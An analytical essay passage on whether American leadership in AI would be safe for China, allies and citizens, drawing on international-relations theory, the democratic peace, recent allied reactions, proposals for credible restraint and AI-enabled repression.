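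Past empires had a similar problem. Rome never found a stable frontier, and Britain took more of Africa and Asia than it had intended, partly because disorder beyond each outpost seemed to threaten it. Jervis thought the American frontier was ideological, since many American leaders believed their country could be safe only among other democracies. On that view, being a democracy can give the leading state another reason to expand. A country that led in AI might also struggle to find a secure frontier. Anthropic already worries about whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and a country that wanted to feel secure about this would have to care about data centres almost everywhere.

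In *Unipolarity*, Jervis asked how a unipolar system would work under Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, and conceded that there would surely be major differences. He still expected the leader to be hard to restrain "no matter how benign its intentions or domestic regime". Legro comes closer to Amodei's view in *Sell unipolarity?*. He argues that scholars overvalue polarity, treating it as an invisible fence that confines states like dogs in electronic collars. If he is right, what the United States wants matters more than how many rivals it has.

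### Peace between democracies

The strongest evidence that regime type matters is that democracies very rarely fight one another. Jack Levy called this the closest thing to an empirical law in international relations. The pattern fits Amodei's remark to Schneider that he would think quite differently about a more liberal China. If both AI powers were democracies, the record suggests that having two would be fairly safe.

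The finding that democracies rarely fight each other doesn't apply to the United States and China, because China isn't a democracy. Michael Doyle, whose work revived interest in the democratic peace in the 1980s, found that democracies fight at least their share of wars against other kinds of state. Waltz thought democracy might even cause some of these wars, because citizens of a democracy tend to regard undemocratic governments as bad whatever they do, and may decide that the way to secure peace is to replace them. He quotes a senior Reagan administration official, who said the administration had debated whether it could dictate another country's form of government and concluded that it had a right to subvert undemocratic governments but not democratic ones.

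Waltz also doubted the finding itself. In 1898 Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile, and he agreed with Layne that fear of Germany held them back more than their shared form of government did. The definition of democracy also shifts, and a democracy that goes to war with another country is unlikely to keep calling that country a democracy. Some American scholars considered imperial Germany a model of modern democratic government until the First World War began.

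Waltz's other examples are of powerful democracies that undermined weak ones without a war. In Chile, the United States worked against the elected president, Salvador Allende. In the Dominican Republic, military officers overthrew the elected president, Juan Bosch, in 1963. When Bosch's supporters tried to restore him in 1965, the United States sent 23,000 troops within a week. Waltz wrongly writes that the Americans toppled Bosch, but the case still supports his point because the troops helped keep an elected leader out of office. Neither case counts as a war between democracies, so neither appears in the statistics.

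This evidence suggests that in a unipolar AI world, the members of an American-led coalition would be unlikely to fight one another. It gives much less reason to think that a weak member would be safe from the United States if it elected a government Washington disliked, and no reason to think that Iran would be safe.

### Weaker restraints at home

Voters, legislators and the press may restrain a democratic government less when their country has no equally powerful rival. People who trust democracies with power usually count on those restraints. Ikenberry and colleagues argue that the Soviet threat made the American public and interest groups defer to the government on foreign policy, that it also made the government cautious, and that both effects ended when the threat disappeared. In *Dead Center*, Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007) likewise argue that American primacy gave Republicans and Democrats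 less reason to cooperate and made acting alone more attractive.

In *Free hand abroad, divide and rule at home* (World Politics, 2009), Snyder, Shapiro and Bloch-Elkon apply this to the invasion of Iraq. A dominant state could just as well use its freedom to stay out of other people's wars, so they call it glib to say that America invaded "because it could". According to the abstract, dominance made the immediate costs of war look manageable, while the real costs were indirect and years away, so politicians could argue about them almost without limit. After the attacks of 2001, a group with strong ideological beliefs used terrorism as a wedge issue, one that divides the opposing party's voters, as politicians had long done with domestic issues.

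This account of one war is plausible, but it can't establish a general rule. It does fit Hägerdal and colleagues' finding that American interventions became more frequent after 1990. By reducing American deaths, AI could again make war less immediately harmful to the United States.

AI could also let a president get around Congress. Patell and Guest point out that American law already gives presidents a lot of room to act alone. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who has sent forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya weren't "hostilities". A 2014 reform bill would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant conflict, which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than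 a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. If it were a covert action, the president could in some circumstances tell only eight members of Congress, or tell them afterwards. American voters and legislators might therefore learn too late to prevent the kind of attack that China would fear most from an AI leader.

### What allies said in 2025 and 2026

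If Ikenberry's theory is right, allies should find American power tolerable and fairly predictable. Many stopped describing it that way after Trump returned to office in January 2025. On the night he won Germany's election that February, Friedrich Merz said that Europe should become independent of the United States step by step. In December, Denmark's military intelligence service reported that the United States was using economic threats to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. A month later Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory, but withdrew the threat within days.

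According to *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that same month that the idea of a rules-based order had always been "partially false", because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. He also said that American hegemony had helped to provide benefits such as open sea lanes. Canadians seem to have similarly mixed views. In a Pew Research Center survey published in July 2025, 59% named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and 55% named it as their most important ally.

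Commentators disagree about how new this is. *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) contrasts it with the years after the Cold War, when officials of both American parties used their country's power freely but believed that a liberal order would benefit everyone. In *What comes after America's retreat?*, Skidelsky (2026) treats the tariffs and the strain in NATO as parts of one retreat from hegemony, though he admits that the bombing of Iran is hard to reconcile with this view.

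These events favour Waltz over Ikenberry on one point, because institutions didn't stop a president from threatening allies when he decided that the old bargains no longer served American interests. Since the alliances survived, the institutions and the allies' lack of alternatives may both have helped to limit the damage. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) argues that no other democracy could uphold a new order and that autocrats are already moving into the gap. That supports Amodei's preference for American leadership over the likely alternatives, but it also means allied governments may stay in an American-led AI coalition out of necessity while trusting it very little.

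Distrust could then make the coalition less useful. Drezner argues that the United States is weakening its control over the networks other countries depend on, because it uses that control against allies and for too many purposes, which encourages rivals to build alternatives. Allies are already investing in sovereign AI partly for this reason.

Ikenberry could answer that the fault lies with one president rather than with American institutions. Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, notes that Ikenberry distinguishes American hegemony from the liberal order more generally. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens the case for an American lead in AI. If American hegemony can exist without the liberal order, the United States could keep the lead and abandon the order that made other states willing to accept it.

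### Could a leader promise restraint?

If China can't rely on American democracy for its safety, the United States could try to reassure it in other ways. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not use overwhelming AI to destroy another country's independence, even if it could. They divide the measures into costly signals, which change what the United States would gain or lose, and foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of attack.

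A penalty deters a government from breaking a promise only if keeping the promise avoids the penalty and the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 10 from dominating China. If it would lose 3 by breaking its promise, it breaks the promise and still gains 7. If it would lose 12, it keeps its word. But if it loses the 12 at the start, whatever it does later, the loss doesn't deter it, because attacking still leaves it 10 better off than not attacking. An aggressive government might accept that loss anyway to avoid an early war, so China couldn't tell from the loss what kind of government it was dealing with.

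The simplest way to attach a penalty to breaking a promise is to make the promise in public. Democracies should be good at this, since voters can punish a leader who lies. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

They prefer a signal with a material cost. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but doing that while attacking China would be harder than attacking China alone. Both Washington and Beijing would also have to trust the host, and there may not be many such countries.

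Their example of a foreclosure guarantee is an "active shield", a weapon that works only for defence. For instance, a missile could disable itself on entering another country's airspace, which is a fairly simple rule because the missile only has to track its own location. A weapon that fires only after an attack would have to detect the attack, and either side might try to fool it. China would also need proof that nobody could remove the restriction and that the United States wasn't building ordinary missiles as well.

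Two difficulties affect most of these measures. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change after it has made its promise. Autocrats can change their minds too, but elections make the problem worse for a democracy because it replaces its leaders on a publicly known schedule. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 and left the agreement in 2018 under a new president. Its broader aims are also unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America Revived* describes several competing schools of American strategy, including one that would concentrate on the Western Hemisphere and one that follows Trump's personal preferences.

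Patell and Guest conclude that if China were sure the United States would gain overwhelming power and want to use it, a credible promise of restraint would be difficult, though perhaps possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think restraint is more feasible under realistic uncertainty, since China may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy China's independence. If Beijing thought each of these three things 60% likely, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at about 22%. Measures that lowered only the last figure to 40% would reduce the combined chance to about 14%. That is below the threshold of about one in six in the simple model of preventive war, so in that model it would be enough to keep the peace.

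The promise may also need to last only until China catches up. Even so, Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the most demanding measures today, and they don't claim that restraint is the best available strategy.

### Cheaper repression

The case for American leadership is strongest on repression. Anthropic argues that AI could replace human police and informers, and earlier autocrats needed many of both. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and ran well over 100,000 informers in a country of about 16 million. That October, security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march past them, and the government fell within weeks. Armed robots would fire on a crowd if ordered to, so a dictatorship that had them might last much longer than earlier ones.

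If so, which state leads in AI may matter more than how many lead. Two balanced superpowers can deter each other from attacking, but that doesn't protect the people in either one from their own government. A dominant autocracy could also supply its methods of control to friendly rulers everywhere. Even 404 Media, which called the choice a false one, said it would take an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one. Most people in democracies would probably agree.

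An American lead would do more to protect other countries from Chinese domination than to protect Chinese citizens from their own government. Reading messages and recognising faces don't require the best model, so Chinese models a year or two behind the American ones would probably be good enough for surveillance.

AI could also concentrate power inside the United States. American officials and soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and a president who wanted to ignore an election or a court would need many of them to obey. If AI did their work, the president would need fewer people, perhaps only those who controlled the models. A few companies build the best American models, so a small group of executives might also gain unusual power, with or without the government's help. A wide lead over China would add to the danger, because no foreign country would have equally good AI to help it resist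 an American autocracy.

The United States has safeguards that China lacks, including independent courts, opposition parties, a free press, and AI companies that can refuse to sell to the government. Congress could strengthen them by limiting how agencies use AI against citizens and by requiring human approval for the use of force. But Amodei's argument assumes that the United States will remain a democracy for as long as its lead lasts, which is a much larger assumption if the lead might become permanent than if it lasts two years. Waltz cited the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, as a reminder that a state can stop being the right sort of democracy. Beijing would also have reason to worry about such a change, because a president whom Congress and the courts could no longer restrain at home would be even harder to hold to a promise made abroad.
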